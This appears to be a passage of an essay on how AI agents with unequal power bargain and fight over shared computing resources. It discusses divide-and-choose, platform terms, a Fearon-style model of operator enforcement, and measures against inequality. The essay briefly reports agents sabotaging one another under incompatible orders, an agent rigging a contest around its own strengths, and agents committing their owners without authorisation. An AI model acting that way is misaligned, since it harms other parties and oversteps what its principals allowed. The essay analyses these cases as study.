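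An agent can also stop and ask a person. In Anthropic's experiment with three incompatible orders, some agents did this after they had worked out what was happening. Of these methods, only this one lets the principals change the orders, which were the real cause of the dispute in that experiment. But a person may take hours to reply. A side that already controls the server has no reason to hurry, and a side with an urgent deadline may concede rather than wait. A sensible rule would restore the last arrangement that everyone accepted and keep it in place until the person decides.

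### Who sets the terms?

Someone has to write the rules for all of these institutions. If the stronger agent writes them, they may favour that agent even when they look neutral, as in the contest that one of Anthropic's agents designed around its own strengths.

A traditional safeguard is to let one side divide and the other choose. The chooser can take the part it prefers, so neither side envies the other. But the divider can still do much better if it knows what the chooser wants. Suppose two agents share 60 daytime and 40 night-time hours on a computer. The first can use any hour, but the second can use only daytime hours. If the first agent divides and knows this, it can offer a choice between 31 daytime hours and a package of 29 daytime and 40 night-time hours. The second agent takes the 31 hours, and the first keeps 69. If the second agent divides instead, and knows the first can use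 any hour, it can offer a choice between 49 daytime hours and a package of 11 daytime and 40 night-time hours. The first agent takes the package of 51 hours, leaving the second with 49.

So the right to propose the terms is worth 18 daytime hours to the second agent, but it can use that right only if it knows what the other side wants. For something like the programming contest, the agents could ask an outsider to pick the tests, or draw them at random from a list they had all contributed to. They could also agree on the rules before any of them knew which side it would be on. They would still need their principals' consent, because an agent that agrees to a contest may be giving up something its owner never authorised it to risk.

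Platforms raise the same problem on a larger scale, because they write the terms of service for everyone else's agents. A platform that runs its own agent has a reason to make access harder for its rivals. Pattison and colleagues accept limits that prevent fraud or overload, but not ones that merely protect the platform's competitive position. A platform could claim that a limit protecting its position was there to prevent fraud or overload, so an outsider would need to be able to check.

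### Would fairer dealings be more peaceful?

Making agents more equal does not remove the usual reasons for them to clash. Anthropic's three agents were copies of one model and still sabotaged one another. Basic agents for every principal, matched negotiators and equal budgets would not have helped, because each agent would still have had orders to put a different program on the same server.

The operator could have prevented that fight without making the agents more equal, either by providing three servers or by saying in advance which agent was in charge of the one they had. Similarly, overload almost disappeared in Johnson's experiments once the resource could serve most of the agents. Clear ownership can prevent conflict even if one party owns nearly everything, provided that someone enforces it.

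Fearon's model shows how much enforcement this takes. In the earlier example, group A has a 70% chance of winning all 100 units of computing power in a fight, which would cost it 10 units. Now suppose an operator sometimes reverses the result and restores the original division. If A holds *s* units and the operator reverses the result with probability *r*, A can expect this from attacking:

(1 − *r*) × 70 + *r* × *s* − 10

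A has nothing to gain from attacking once this is no more than *s*.

| Units A holds now | How often the operator must reverse a fight to deter A |
|---|---|
| 20 | 80% of the time |
| 50 | 50% of the time |
| 60 to 80 | Never |

An operator that reversed takeovers fairly reliably could therefore protect even an equal division between groups of unequal strength, and one that reversed every takeover would protect any division from attack.

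Some measures for reducing inequality could make a fight more likely, because closely matched groups may misjudge who would win, and a group that is about to lose its lead has a reason to attack first. In Hughes and colleagues' experiment, envious agents destroyed a richer neighbour's apples, so training agents to dislike inequality could also backfire.

Three measures could plausibly reduce both inequality and conflict. An enforced quota for each owner stops a rich owner from taking more by running more copies. It also removes the reason to flood a queue, because extra requests no longer win extra capacity. Reliable ways to check agents' claims would protect weaker negotiators from bluffs and make two groups less likely to misjudge each other's strength. Binding agreements could also reduce inequality and conflict, if the weaker side made them before its position got worse. These are inferences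 from the models and from what agents did in other experiments. No one has yet compared the same unequal groups with and without these measures to see whether they fight less.

The order in which an operator introduces these measures could matter as much as which ones it chooses. If the operator narrows the gap between two rival groups before it can reverse a takeover, the stronger group has a reason to attack and a chance to keep what it wins. Once the operator can reliably undo an attack, it can redistribute computing power with much less risk.
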